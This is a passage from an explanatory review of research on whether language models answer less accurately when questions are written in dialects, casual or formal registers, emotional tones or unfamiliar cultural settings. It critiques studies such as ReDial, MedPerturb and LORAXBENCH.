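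The team hired 13 speakers of African American English through a data company, and gave the programming questions to those with a background in computer science. Each question then went through four steps:

1. One speaker rewrote the question. Writers could add fillers to make it sound natural, but had to leave numbers, units, names and code alone.
2. A second speaker checked that it sounded natural and edited it if necessary.
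3. People who did not speak the dialect checked that the essential information was still there.
4. GPT-4o judged three times whether the rewrite was a valid paraphrase. If it said no every time, a person looked at the question again.

The speakers revised faulty rewrites until they passed. The writing tool blocked copying and pasting to discourage them from using a chatbot.

These checks are stricter than those behind most dialect tests, but someone who doesn't speak the dialect can confirm that every number is still there and miss a change in how the numbers relate. The team also did not have people solve the rewritten questions, so there are no human scores to show whether the rewrites are harder.

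### What the average hides

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models, which the team tested in late 2024. "Step by step" means the prompt told the model to reason before answering, which OpenAI's o1 does without being told. The falls are calculated from unrounded scores.

| Model and prompt | All questions, Standardized English | All questions, dialect | Fall | Planning, Standardized English | Planning, dialect |
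|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, plain | 89.2 | 86.6 | 2.6 | 94.2 | 92.5 |
| GPT-4o, plain | 83.2 | 71.6 | 11.6 | 78.3 | 31.2 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 82.6 | 78.4 | 4.3 | 76.2 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, plain | 86.5 | 81.0 | 5.5 | 87.9 | 71.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, step by step | 86.8 | 81.1 | 5.8 | 90.0 | 77.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, plain | 66.3 | 59.9 | 6.4 | 39.2 | 11.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, step by step | 75.9 | 71.1 | 4.9 | 57.9 | 50.0 |

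All of these falls are statistically significant by McNemar's test, even after a correction for the number of models and prompts.

GPT-4o's fall of 11.6 points was mostly on the planning questions, so it doesn't show that the model struggles with the dialect in general. With the plain prompt, it lost 141 correct answers overall, 113 of them on the 240 planning questions. On the other 976 questions it lost only 28, which is less than 3 points.

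The step-by-step instruction contains no information about the dialect, yet it raised GPT-4o's planning score in the dialect from 31.2% to 66.2%. GPT-4o must therefore have understood many of the questions it had been getting wrong. It probably worked through the steps without being told to when the question was in Standardized English, but more often answered immediately when the question was in the dialect. On the other three kinds of question, the loss was 28 answers both with and without the instruction.

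This remedy is unreliable. GPT-4, an older model, lost 6.7 points with the plain prompt and 11.5 with the step-by-step one.

Llama-3.1-70B's average combines changes in opposite directions. With the plain prompt, it lost 67 correct answers on planning questions in the dialect, but its GSM8K score rose from 68.0% in Standardized English to 92.0% in the dialect. The step-by-step instruction raised the Standardized English score to 86.7%, so the model had probably been skipping the working there. If so, the overall fall of 6.4 points partly measures how the wording affected whether the model showed its working.

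The headings of the maths and logic columns appear to be swapped in the main results table. GPT-4o's score under "Logic" in Standardized English is 93.3%, but in the appendix it scores 93.3% on both maths sources and 93.8% and 72.0% on the two logic sources. The summary table has the same error. With the headings corrected, the average scores across the 13 models with plain prompts are as follows.

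| Kind of question | Standardized English | Dialect | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 63.2 | 56.3 | 6.9 |
| Maths | 76.8 | 70.6 | 6.2 |
| Logic | 62.2 | 56.4 | 5.8 |
| Planning | 30.2 | 21.2 | 9.0 |

### Tests of possible explanations

Models may do worse on the dialect because it is less predictable to them, as its higher perplexity indicates. But in the typo test, Llama-3.1-70B and Phi-3-Medium did worse on the dialect than on misspelled questions with similar perplexity, so this is unlikely to be the full explanation for those two models. Phi-3-Mini, the smallest model in the test, did not show this pattern. The comparison is also limited because perplexity is averaged over the whole question. Random typos may mostly affect words that don't matter, while a rewriter may have changed the instruction.

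Lin and colleagues then tested the effect of grammar. They used rules like those in Multi-VALUE to add dialect features to the Standardized English questions, at five densities from none to everywhere possible. Across the five models tested, losses generally grew with density. But for every model except Phi-3-Mini, even the highest density caused a smaller loss than the human rewrites, so the grammar that the rules cover cannot account for the whole loss. The rest could come from vocabulary and conversational habits, as the team believes, or from informality or accidental changes to the questions.

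As support, the researchers point out that GPT-4o tended to have larger losses on questions with more of ReDial's distinguishing words, such as "gotta" and "up". The correlation was 0.32 in absolute value, compared with 0.26 for 12 textbook features such as "finna" and "ain't". Both correlations are weak and may partly reflect the kind of question. The dialect version of the fishing problem, for example, uses "gotta" seven times, mostly to give the order of the steps, and GPT-4o lost most of its answers on planning questions.

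Asking the model to restate the question in Standardized English tests whether the wording causes trouble only while the model is solving the problem. If the model could translate every question accurately, it should then score as well as on the originals. It scored lower, so some meaning was lost either in the model's translation or in the earlier human rewrite. The instruction to restate also raised scores on questions already in Standardized English, which suggests that some of the benefit came from the extra writing.

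The wrong answers seem to have several causes. In one programming question, GPT-4o took "you gon' write a python function, python_function" as a general remark and missed that it had to use that name. The tests presumably call the function by name, so a correct program with another name would fail. A similar problem may explain why Phi-3-Small's programming score fell from 61.5% to 25.2% while its logic score barely changed. ReDial's writers put the instructions about names and answer formats into dialect along with the problems. In many real applications, the developer writes such instructions in Standardized English and only the user's question is in dialect, so these failures would be less common.

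Another question, about a school reading series with 8 books and 10 films, includes an irrelevant detail about how many books and films "you" have finished. GPT-4o ignored this detail in Standardized English but was distracted by it in the dialect. This looks like a real failure of the model, since the dialect version has all the facts needed to answer.

The team counts a third example as a reasoning error, but the problem's wording is probably at fault. A baker sells 4 fewer boxes of apple pie on Saturday than on Sunday, and on Sunday he sells more gingerbread than on Saturday "and 15 more boxes of apple pie". GPT-4o interpreted this as 15 more than on Saturday, which is the natural reading, but identified the contradiction and got stuck. The problem only makes sense if 15 is Sunday's total, so the word "more" is probably a slip that passed all three checks.

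It is unclear how common such slips are. Having the same 13 writers also paraphrase the questions without changing the dialect would have helped to separate the effect of slips from the effect of dialect. Typos and grammatical rules are weaker controls because a program applies them, so they don't reproduce the slips of a writer who misunderstands a question.

Each question also had only one writer. Because 13 people shared the work, one person's habits don't dominate the average, but it is impossible to tell whether a particular question was hard because of the dialect or because of its writer. Of the 11 writers who gave details about themselves, nine were men, all were between 23 and 35, and all had degrees. Older speakers, or those who left school earlier, may write quite differently.

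### Has the gap narrowed?

The best recent evidence comes from *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026), which corrected ReDial and ran it on newer models. Yang removed 16 duplicate questions, 15 of them in planning, and repaired several others. In one, an automatic replacement had changed "newman conway sequence" to "newman conway python_function". The new version has 1,200 questions. The table shows six of the eight models.

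| Model | Step by step, Standardized English | Step by step, dialect | No reasoning, Standardized English | No reasoning, dialect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1 | 88.0 | 63.3 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.5 mini | 90.1 | 86.7 | 57.2 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3, larger version | 92.3 | 87.9 | 50.3 | 47.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7 | 69.3 | 54.0 | 51.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.7 | 65.1 | 51.2 | 49.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 | 50.2 | 41.5 | 36.2 |

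All eight models scored lower in the dialect with both prompts. The losses ranged from 1.5 to 5.7 points, and step-by-step reasoning did not reduce them on average.

GPT-5.5 lost 3.1 points with step-by-step reasoning, compared with 2.6 for o1 in 2024. The two figures are not directly comparable because Yang changed the instructions, asked for planning answers in seconds, and gave the four kinds of question equal weight in the average. Yang also describes the main test as multiple choice, although two models scored 0% on planning without reasoning, which would be almost impossible if they were choosing from a few options.

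Both studies tested Llama 3.1 70B. With step-by-step prompts, its score fell 4.9 points in dialect on the original questions and 4.4 on the cleaned ones. The cleaned questions are therefore probably about as sensitive to dialect as the originals, at least with those prompts. On this evidence, the best models have a smaller gap than GPT-4o had in 2024, but there is no sign that the gap has narrowed since o1.

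The published percentages also show that GPT-5.5's loss is unlikely to be due to chance. Out of 1,200 questions, it got 117 wrong in Standardized English and 154 wrong in the dialect, a net loss of 37. At most 271 results can therefore have changed between versions, so McNemar's statistic is at least 37²/271, or about 5.1. That exceeds the usual threshold of 3.84 for a single test, but Yang ran 16 such tests, which calls for a stricter threshold.

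A 3-point drop in accuracy matters more for a model that makes few mistakes. GPT-5.5 got 8.9% of the questions wrong in Standardized English and 12.0% in African American English, so a speaker of the dialect would get about a third more wrong answers. None of the studies discussed here used the same test on GPT-5.5's successors or on recent Claude and Gemini models.

Yang also repeated the comparison with misspellings on smaller models. On ReDial, the dialect lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, while misspellings and machine translation into other languages lowered it by between 0.04 and 1.2 points. One of the misspelling programs deleted 15% of all characters, which made the text harder to predict than the dialect did. This supports the earlier finding that unpredictability is not the main cause of the drop. But the comparison does not rule out errors in the human rewrites either, because deleting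 letters or using machine translation won't usually turn "15 boxes" into "15 more boxes".

Another possible cause is tokenization, which splits text into the pieces a model reads. A tokenizer may keep "building" whole but split "buildin'" into "build", "in" and an apostrophe. Yang made nine models read every question one character at a time, which treats both spellings alike. The accuracy gap widened for five models and narrowed for four, with no significant overall change. The way a model splits a question when reading it is therefore not enough to explain the gap. The models had still learned from text split in the usual way, so the test provides little evidence about how tokenization affects training.

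### Other dialects of English

ReDial covers one dialect because human rewriting is expensive. Studies of several dialects mostly use rules or language models to produce the questions. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) used Multi-VALUE to put the questions from three multiple-choice tests into six dialects. The tests were BoolQ, MMLU and SciQ, which consists of science exam questions. They left the passages and answers in Standardized English. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-4o mini, the strongest of the three models they tested.

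| Variety | BoolQ | SciQ | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardized English | 87.7 | 97.7 | 71.5 |
| Chicano English | 87.2 | 97.6 | 65.4 |
| Appalachian English | 85.7 | 97.2 | 68.7 |
| Southern English | 85.8 | 97.2 | 69.8 |
| African American English | 85.8 | 97.0 | 69.2 |
| Indian English | 85.4 | 96.5 | 68.8 |
| Singaporean English | 84.6 | 96.1 | 68.7 |

Most of the losses are between half a point and 3 points, and they are largest for Singaporean English on two of the three tests. Yang found that Singaporean and Indian English produced by the same software take fewer tokens than Standardized English, while African American English takes more. The larger losses for Singaporean English are therefore further evidence against tokenization as the main cause.

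The exception is Chicano English, which has the fewest changes but an MMLU score 6.1 points below that of Standardized English. The gap may arise because each dialect score covers only the questions that the rules altered, and these may be harder. The Chicano English score covers 6,772 questions, while the Standardized English score covers 11,672. Pan and colleagues also looked only at the questions that GPT-4o mini had answered correctly in Standardized English. It still answered 95.2% of them correctly in Chicano English, the best result for any dialect on MMLU.

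That second measure is also flawed, because it counts answers that went from right to wrong but not those that went from wrong to right. Gemma 2B, a small Google model, scored 34.1% on MMLU in both Standardized English and Singaporean English, yet it lost 21.6 points by this measure. Guessing would score about 25% on MMLU's four-option questions, so many of Gemma's correct answers were probably luck, and almost any rewording would have changed some of them. The paper's headline figure of up to a 20% loss in accuracy comes from this measure.

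Pan and colleagues also applied one rule at a time. Three rules caused much of the loss: using "it" for "there" in sentences such as "it's a problem", leaving out "is" before a noun, and using "y'all" for "you". Where one of these rules applied, it accounted for at least 45% of the loss caused by the full dialect, and for 64% to 85% in the American dialects the team examined. Training on a few such patterns might therefore help speakers of several dialects. These shares also come from the second measure, so some of the loss may be what any small edit would cause.

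Later projects used language models to broaden the tests. *Trans-EnV* (2025) reports significant performance losses in seven models after converting six benchmarks into 38 varieties of English. Errors in the conversion may have caused some of these losses. Oh and colleagues identify Trans-EnV as the source of the archaic "Thou have any tips" and of the faulty example that taught a model to leave out the day.

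*EnDive* (2025) likewise provides dialect versions of BoolQ, GSM8K and other tests, and compares its text with the output of Multi-VALUE. On a measure based on ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that two texts share, its Indian English scored higher than Multi-VALUE's rule-made version on all five tests compared, and its Jamaican English scored lower on all five. A method of conversion can thus suit some dialects better than others, so if a model does worse in Jamaican English than in Indian English, the quality of the conversion is one possible reason.

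Text that people wrote for their own purposes avoids this problem. BESSTIE is a benchmark of sentiment and sarcasm in Australian, British and Indian English. Australian and British English are "inner-circle" varieties, spoken where English is most people's first language, while Indian English is an "outer-circle" variety, spoken where English is an established second language. The survey *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) reports that models tested on BESSTIE transfer less well from inner-circle to outer-circle English, and that the loss is worst for sarcasm.

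Natural text is hard to use for this comparison because its content and labels vary along with the dialect. *Experiences from Creating a Benchmark for Sentiment Classification for Varieties of English* (2024) reports that models did better on longer reviews and when the labels were well separated, and worse when a text had many words that carry sentiment. If Indian reviews in a test set happened to be shorter than British ones, models might score lower on them for that reason alone. Sarcasm also often depends on local knowledge, so a model may miss it even if it knows the dialect.

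### Recognising a dialect

The paired tests all keep the right answer the same in every dialect, but sometimes it should change. An American who asks a shopping assistant for red pants in medium wants trousers, while a British speaker who asks for the same thing wants underwear. This is a conditional shift, and the assistant can only get it right by working out where the user comes from. Oh and colleagues built DialectLLM partly to test this ability in nine national varieties of English. They asked 17 models to identify the variety and to pick the reply that suited it, and even the best models averaged only around 70% on each task.

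Oh and colleagues suggest that models may make errors in question answering and reasoning because they fail to identify the dialect. This explanation is plausible for the red pants example but less so for ReDial. In Yang's experiments, a simple classifier using a model's internal state could tell African American English from Standardized English at least 99% of the time, yet the same kinds of model still made more mistakes in African American English. Apostrophes and spellings probably made the two easy to tell apart, and a model's internal state can reflect these differences without the model using them to interpret the question.

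Models wrote most of the DialectLLM conversations, so a model that learns to identify dialects from them might not recognize those dialects in human text. Oh and colleagues tested this by training Qwen3-8B on their data and evaluating it on part of the International Corpus of English, a collection of real speech and writing from many countries. Its accuracy in naming the dialect rose from 38.9% to 58.3%, so the generated data contains real signs of each dialect. The test didn't measure whether the model would answer people's questions any better.

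### Understanding a dialect and writing it

A model might understand a question in Indian English perfectly and still reply in American English. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) give the example of a customer who asks a company to "prepone" a delivery, meaning to bring it forward. They think such users should at least have the option of a reply in their own variety, and studied whether the training that helps a model understand a dialect also helps it write in that dialect.

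Three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters went through three stages of training. They first learned to predict about 20 million tokens (word pieces) of text from 18 varieties in the International Corpus of English, then to follow instructions, and finally, in preference training, to favour some replies over others. One version of the training targeted dialects in general, and another targeted Australian, Indian or Northern British English.

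The team measured the effect on understanding with the GLUE tests and their VALUE versions in African American English. The table shows the scores at the start and after the second stage of the general version.

| Model | GLUE, before | VALUE, before | GLUE, after | VALUE, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.4 | 56.1 | 64.0 | 65.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.9 | 43.2 | 49.3 | 43.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.8 | 52.8 | 50.8 | 43.7 |

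The gap between the two tests shrank for all three models, but only Qwen improved much in the dialect. Llama's gap fell from 9.7 to 5.5 points mainly because it got worse at Standardized English, and Gemma got worse on both tests. A smaller gap therefore doesn't prove that a model works better for speakers of the dialect.

The third stage, preference training, changed these scores by less than 2 points but visibly changed how the models wrote. Painter and colleagues call this the robustness–generation gap, meaning that tests of understanding don't detect most of the effect of preference training on a model's own use of dialect. However, one form of preference training cut Gemma's score for identifying dialects from 26.4% to 13.7%, so their claim that this stage hardly affects benchmarks is too broad.

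Two native or near-native speakers of each dialect compared replies from versions of Llama without knowing which version wrote them. They found replies more dialectal when the model had been trained for one dialect. But GRPO, the training method that optimized most aggressively for dialect features, did not produce the replies they found most dialectal.

The way the team scored replies during training may explain this. GRPO has the model write several replies to a prompt and reinforces those with the highest score, which in this case was:

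R = 0.8 · D + 0.1 · M₁ + 0.1 · M₂

M₁ and M₂ measure whether the reply keeps the meaning of a reference answer. D comes from a classifier that estimates the probability pᵢ that each dialect feature i is present:

D = log(1 + Σ pᵢ)

The score thus rewards a reply for any features the classifier detects, correctly or not, even if a speaker would not combine them or notice them. In a separate linguistic analysis, the GRPO models' replies had the fewest recognisable dialect markers.

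The list of features may also be part of the problem. The classifier and the dialect examples used in training both rely on eWAVE, the atlas of grammatical features. Oh and colleagues asked native linguists which eWAVE features a chatbot should use in its own replies, and the linguists rejected up to 90% of them, depending on the dialect. All the linguists recognised "like", as in "I am, like, really tired", as common in their variety, but all said a model should not write it.

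## Does a change of formality or tone change the answer?

Changing the formality or tone of a message can change a model's answer. In tests using patients' messages, it has changed whether models told patients to stay at home or see a doctor. These results are hard to interpret because rewriting a message in another tone often changes its content too. A casual complaint may sound angrier than its formal version, and a patient's frightened tone may be medically useful information.

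### How researchers measure and change formality

Much of the research on formality in English uses GYAFC, Grammarly's Yahoo Answers Formality Corpus, which contains 110,000 pairs of informal and formal sentences. Rao and Tetreault (2018), in *Dear Sir or Madam, May I Introduce the GYAFC Dataset*, describe how they took informal sentences from Yahoo Answers, a website where people answered each other's questions, and paid crowdworkers to rewrite them formally. One crowdworker rewrote "Gotta see both sides of the story" as "You have to consider both sides of the story".

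To measure formality, people rate sentences from −3 (very informal) to 3 (very formal), and a classifier trained on their ratings scores the rest. In one half of GYAFC's training data, the original sentences averaged −1.06 and the rewrites 0.12, which is about neutral. These averages are rough, since the classifier's scores correlated with people's ratings at only 0.56.

In a sample of GYAFC rewrites, 47% rephrased something, 46% changed capital letters, 40% changed punctuation and 12% expanded contractions such as "I'd". So if a model does better on the formal half of the dataset, the reason could be the more formal phrasing or the corrected capitals and punctuation.

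Yu, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Casual as an Anchor*, argue that most of the "formal" sentences are really casual. They divide formality into three levels and give an example of each:

- **Informal:** "LOL that was sooo weird", followed by more slang and an emoticon
- **Casual:** "Hey, I'm not sure what happened, but it was quite weird."
- **Formal:** "It appears that an unexpected event occurred, the nature of which remains unclear."

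GPT-4o applied this definition to 1,000 of GYAFC's formal sentences, and only 98 qualified. An existing formality classifier had accepted 91.1% of all the formal sentences. The new definition is strict because it is based on hedging, abstract nouns and passive verbs, which are more typical of an official report than a polite email. A model that handles GYAFC's formal and informal sentences equally well may therefore still have trouble with the language of a contract.

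### When rewriting changes the feeling

Formal writing tends to avoid emotional words, so a formal rewrite can soften an opinion. Yu and colleagues measured this by having GPT-4o rewrite several kinds of text and using a classifier to label the sentiment. The label changed for 14.0% of general texts, 17.5% of reviews, 20.0% of reactions to events, 21.5% of professional messages and 24.5% of social media posts and chats. Judging by the published counts, there were 200 texts of each kind.

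Suppose a researcher has a model rewrite 200 casual reviews formally and keeps the original labels. If the rewriting changes the sentiment of 35 reviews (17.5%), their labels are now wrong. A perfect sentiment model would score 82.5%, and the researcher might conclude that formal language had lowered its accuracy by 17.5 points.

The real damage to a test could be smaller or larger. The classifier that detected these changes may be sensitive to formality and so report some changes of sentiment that a reader would not notice. People could settle this by labelling the formal versions without seeing the originals.

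This is less of a problem for arithmetic. If a formal rewrite removes a friend's complaint about the price of the school trip, John still needs $100. This fits the FLUKE results, in which casual wording affected maths problems much less than instructions.

A formal rewrite can damage a maths problem by filling in something the original left out. "Hes got 50" is clear in a text message about money, but a formal version has to specify the unit, and the rewriter may guess wrong. Yu and colleagues found that such gaps made informal sentences harder to rewrite. One model turned "good god how old are you" into a remark about "the age of the individual in question", so it was no longer clear who was being asked. Even after training on the team's data, which covers three levels of formality, OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-nano kept the meaning in only about 85% of the rewrites that reached the right level.

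Formal rewriting can also help a model. Yao and Yu (2021), in *Improving Formality Style Transfer with Context-Aware Rule Injection*, trained BERT and RoBERTa to recognise emotion and irony in tweets, and tested whether cleaning up the tweets first helped. Normalising only the spelling changed scores by between −0.5 and 0.4 points on a 100-point scale. Their best formality rewriter raised every score, by 0.2 to 2.6 points. Informal phrasing therefore caused these two old models slightly more difficulty than unusual spelling did.

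The models received the original tweet together with its formal version, so any feeling lost in the rewrite was still present in the input. Relying on the rewrite alone would be riskier. In one example, a person calls themselves "a big intro", meaning an introvert, and a rewriter that ignores context produces "I am a big introduction".

### Patient notes in MedPerturb

Medicine is a good place to study tone because researchers can ask clinicians to respond to the same altered messages. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *The MedPerturb Dataset*, compared four models with 36 medical students, whom they call clinicians. The models were GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3, and Palmyra-Med, a model specialised in medicine. Everyone answered three yes-or-no questions about each patient:

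- Should the patient manage the problem at home?
- Should the patient come to a clinic or emergency department?
- Does the patient need a test, a referral or some other medical resource?

The dataset contains 800 notes. To test changes of gender and style, the team used 50 messages from cancer patients, with medical summaries generated by GPT-4, and 50 health questions from Reddit. Each message or question appears in its original form, with the patient's gender swapped, with gender removed, in uncertain language and in "colourful" language. To test changes of format, the team took 100 medical case descriptions and had GPT-4 turn each into a conversation between a doctor and a patient, and then into a summary of what the patient had said.

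In one of the cancer cases, a woman on chemotherapy writes that she almost passed out when she got up, but her husband caught her. The gender-swapped version is about a man whose wife caught him. In the uncertain version, the patient thinks she "might have almost passed out" and wonders about low blood pressure. In the colourful version, she is "totally freaked out" and asks whether to go to the emergency room. Llama-3-8B wrote the uncertain and colourful versions. On average, it made the Reddit posts 62% longer when adding uncertainty and 45% longer when adding colour, so these rewrites changed much more than a few words.

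The models were far more cautious than the students. They almost never recommended managing a problem at home, while the students recommended it about 37 percentage points more often. Gourabathina and colleagues also concluded that changes in gender and style affected the models' decisions more than the students'.

Their evidence for that second conclusion is weak because of how they measured stability. They used mutual information, which is high if knowing the answer to the original note helps to predict the answer to the altered one:

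MI = Σ P(a, b) · log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

Here a is the answer to the original note, b is the answer to the altered note, and the sum covers all four combinations of yes and no. If a model answers "no" to home care for all 100 patients in both versions, P(no, no) is 1 and the mutual information is log 1, or 0. A student who answers "yes" for 50 patients and "no" for 50, then changes five answers in each direction, scores about 0.37. By this measure the student is more stable than the model, despite changing ten answers when the model changed none. The real models were close to the model in this example, since they nearly always answered "no" to home care and "yes" to further resources.

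Other results in the same study suggest that the students did respond to style. The table shows in how many of the 100 cases the majority of students agreed with the majority of model answers. The counts combine the published percentages for the cancer messages and the Reddit posts.

| Version of the note | Home care | Visit | Tests or other resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 46 | 76 | 60 |
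| Gender swapped | 47 | 66 | 64 |
| Gender removed | 43 | 74 | 72 |
| Uncertain | 58 | 82 | 62 |
| Colourful | 89 | 92 | 91 |

With colourful language, agreement about home care rose from 46 cases to 89. Gourabathina and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to fewer recommendations of home care and more of medical resources. The models had hardly ever recommended home care even without colourful language, so the students must have been mostly responsible for the change. No student saw two versions of the same case, so some of the change may reflect differences between the students who read each version. But a rise of 43 cases is hard to explain if the students ignored style.

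### When is a changed recommendation an error?

A changed recommendation is an error only if the new wording adds no clinical information. If a patient sounds much more worried, a doctor may reasonably suspect that the symptoms are worse than described. The colourful version of the chemotherapy message also adds a question about the emergency room, and the uncertain version makes it less clear that the patient nearly fainted. Different advice in these cases might therefore be correct.

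The students' answers help show whether a rewrite changed the medical question. If clinicians give the same advice for both versions and a model does not, the model has probably reacted to something irrelevant. If the clinicians also change their advice, the rewrite may have changed the question, and the original answer is no longer reliable for scoring the model.

Clinicians are an imperfect standard, though. These were students aged 24 to 29 who often disagreed with each other. Doctors can also be biased by the way a patient talks, and a model that agrees with them may share that bias. Gourabathina and colleagues chose these styles partly because earlier research had linked them to worse care.

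The format changes can lose information. In one case, a doctor examines a 45-year-old man with an itchy rash and describes scaly patches on his face and scalp. The summary leaves out his age, sex and most of the examination, and adds that he has no known allergies, which the original never mentioned. When given summaries, the students recommended home care over 30% more often and further resources about 20% less often, while the models' average recommendations hardly changed. Gourabathina and colleagues suggest that the summaries may have left out important details, or that models may understand text from other models better than people do. If important details were missing, the students had good reason to change their advice, and the models may have kept theirs stable because they missed the difference.

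Asking a model all three questions at once instead of separately changed 11% to 21% of its recommendations, depending on the model and question. The researchers set the temperature to 0 for this comparison, so little of the change was random. A test of tone therefore needs to keep everything else in the prompt the same.

### Typing errors compared with tone

A patient who is upset may also type badly, so it helps to test tone and typing separately. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested them separately on about 200 cancer messages and Reddit posts, using GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a smaller version of Palmyra-Med. The models wrote free-text replies to each patient, and Llama-3-8B extracted the three recommendations from the replies.

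The team also asked each original question several times to see how often the advice changed by chance, and subtracted that rate. A 7 in the table therefore means the advice changed 7 percentage points more often than when the message stayed the same. The last column covers cases in which the model switched to recommending that the patient manage at home, although clinicians had said the patient should not.

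| Change to the message | Home care advice changed | Visit advice changed | Switched wrongly to home care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
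| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 2.9 |

Almost any change to the text altered some of the advice on home care. Typing errors and changes to spacing, punctuation and letter case added about 5 to 7 points, uncertain language about 10 and colourful language about 13. Tone may therefore have had an effect beyond small edits, but the margins of error are wide (plus or minus 4.7 points for colourful language). Llama-3-8B also reworded the messages when it changed their tone, while a simple program made the typing changes. A neutral paraphrase by the same model would show how much of the extra effect came from tone.

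The changes rank differently in the last column. Lower case led to more wrong switches to home care than uncertain language did, although capital letters should carry no medical information. Uncertain language led to no more of these errors than most of the typing changes did.

Gourabathina and colleagues report that total accuracy on these messages did not change despite the wrong switches, so other answers must have switched from wrong to right. The wrong switches are still a problem for patients, because failing to send someone to a doctor can be more dangerous than sending them unnecessarily. After most of the changes, women were also more likely than men to be wrongly advised against a visit.

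The answer key comes from clinicians' responses to the original messages, so it may not suit the colourful versions. In MedPerturb, the students recommended home care less often when the language was colourful. If they were right to do so, a model that switches to home care for a colourful message is wrong by the existing key and would probably also be wrong by a key written for the colourful versions.

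The team then tested diagnosis on 1,333 medical cases, without the changes of tone. Every kind of edit lowered accuracy by 5.2 to 9.1 points, whether the models saw the full case description, a conversation or a summary. Even extra spaces lowered it by 8.7 points on the full descriptions. Such different edits had oddly similar effects, and the way the researchers processed all the altered cases may have contributed. Typing errors do not always do this much harm, since misspellings had little effect in Yang's tests on ReDial.

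How confidently someone states an opinion can also change the answer. *Susceptibility of Large Language Models to User-Driven Factors in Medical Queries* (2025) reports that GPT-4o became less accurate on medical questions when the prompt included someone else's opinion in assertive terms, and advises users to hedge. But a definite opinion is stronger evidence than a tentative one, at least if the person has grounds for it. To isolate the effect of tone, a test would have to hold the source and strength of the evidence constant, for example by saying that a doctor is 70% sure in both versions and changing only how bluntly the doctor speaks.

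GPT-4, GPT-4o and these Llama and Palmyra models are several generations old. Their weaknesses are worth testing for in current chatbots, but the percentages may not apply.

### Is formal language easier for models?

One might expect models to handle formal English better than casual English, since it resembles books, news articles and most benchmarks. Languages whose formal and casual registers use different everyday words are a good test of this assumption. In Javanese, for example, "me" is *kula* in formal speech and *aku* in casual speech. People use formal Javanese with parents, bosses and some strangers, and using the wrong register can seem rude.

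*LORAXBENCH* (Aji and Cohn, 2025) tested models on formal and casual versions of Javanese, Sundanese and Madurese, three languages of Indonesia. Professional translators who were native speakers translated the same Indonesian questions into both registers, and other native speakers checked the translations. The tasks included reading comprehension, general knowledge, cultural questions and translation into Indonesian. The models ranged from small open ones to Google's Gemini 2.5.

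Every model did better in casual than formal Javanese on every task. Results for Sundanese and Madurese showed no consistent pattern. Formal language is therefore not inherently easier or harder for models.

Aji and Cohn think models do better in the register that appears more often in their training data. People use casual Javanese in daily conversation and in most of the Javanese Wikipedia, and they rarely write formal Javanese. Speakers of Sundanese and Madurese use their formal registers more, including online, which could explain why neither register has a clear advantage in those languages.

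This explanation is plausible but untested, because the team did not count how often each register appears in the models' training data. It also fits poorly with their observation that the Sundanese Wikipedia is written in the casual register too. That should favour casual Sundanese, unless enough formal text elsewhere offsets it.

The difference in vocabulary between registers does not explain the results either. About 59% of the distinct words in the formal Javanese questions also appear in the casual ones, compared with 71% for Sundanese and 50% for Madurese. If unfamiliar words alone caused the difficulty, we might expect Madurese to show the largest and most consistent gap.

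Translation quality is another possible cause. Few people are fluent in every register of these languages, so a translator might write less natural formal Javanese than casual Javanese. Native speakers could score both versions to help rule this out. Researchers could then test the training-data explanation directly by counting the formal and casual words in an open model's public training data and checking whether the model does better in the more common register.

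## Do unfamiliar names, foods and customs make the same problem harder?

Unfamiliar cultural details probably make a problem slightly harder for language models. In two studies that rewrote school maths problems to set them in other countries, models from early 2025 or earlier typically scored 2 or 3 points lower on the new versions. Faulty rewrites and misread currencies explain some of that drop, so the effect of culture itself is smaller and hard to measure.

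### Robustness and knowledge

A robustness test changes cultural details that don't affect the answer. In one GSM8K problem, John fills a 120-cubic-foot pool at $0.10 per cubic foot, and the answer is the total cost, $12. The answer is still 12 if the customer is Barbarah from Haiti and the currency is the gourde.

A knowledge test asks questions whose answers depend on the culture. For example, the traditional New Year's food is different in Japan and Italy. A model that gets such a question wrong lacks a fact about the country, whereas a model that calculates John's bill correctly but gets Barbarah's wrong has failed at a sum it is able to do.

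A rewrite can accidentally turn a robustness test into a knowledge test. Another GSM8K problem asks how many legs 5 dogs, 2 cats and 10 birds have. The Somali version by Karim and colleagues keeps the rest of the question in English but changes the animals to 5 "maroodi", 2 "shabeel" and 10 "gorgor". Claude 3.5 Sonnet took a gorgor, which is a bird of prey, for a giraffe, and counted 68 legs instead of 48. Its arithmetic was right, so the error came from not knowing the Somali word.

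### Versions for six countries

Karim and colleagues adapted GSM8K for Pakistan, which they know at first hand, and for one poor and probably under-represented country on each of five other continents. They worked in four steps:

1. GPT-4o replaced the cultural details in each question, such as names, foods, currencies and family roles, with placeholders. It found none in 121 of the 1,319 test questions, which left 1,198.
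2. The researchers searched the web by hand for local replacements for 54 kinds of detail.
3. A program filled in the placeholders and left the numbers alone.
4. Two of the researchers checked GPT-4o's placeholders in 130 questions. One found 74% of the questions fully correct and the other 79%. The team then corrected the whole set in several rounds, but gives no error rate for the finished questions.

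Each of 14 models answered every question three times, and the team counted a question as correct only if all three answers were right. The table shows the falls for nine of the models, in percentage points.

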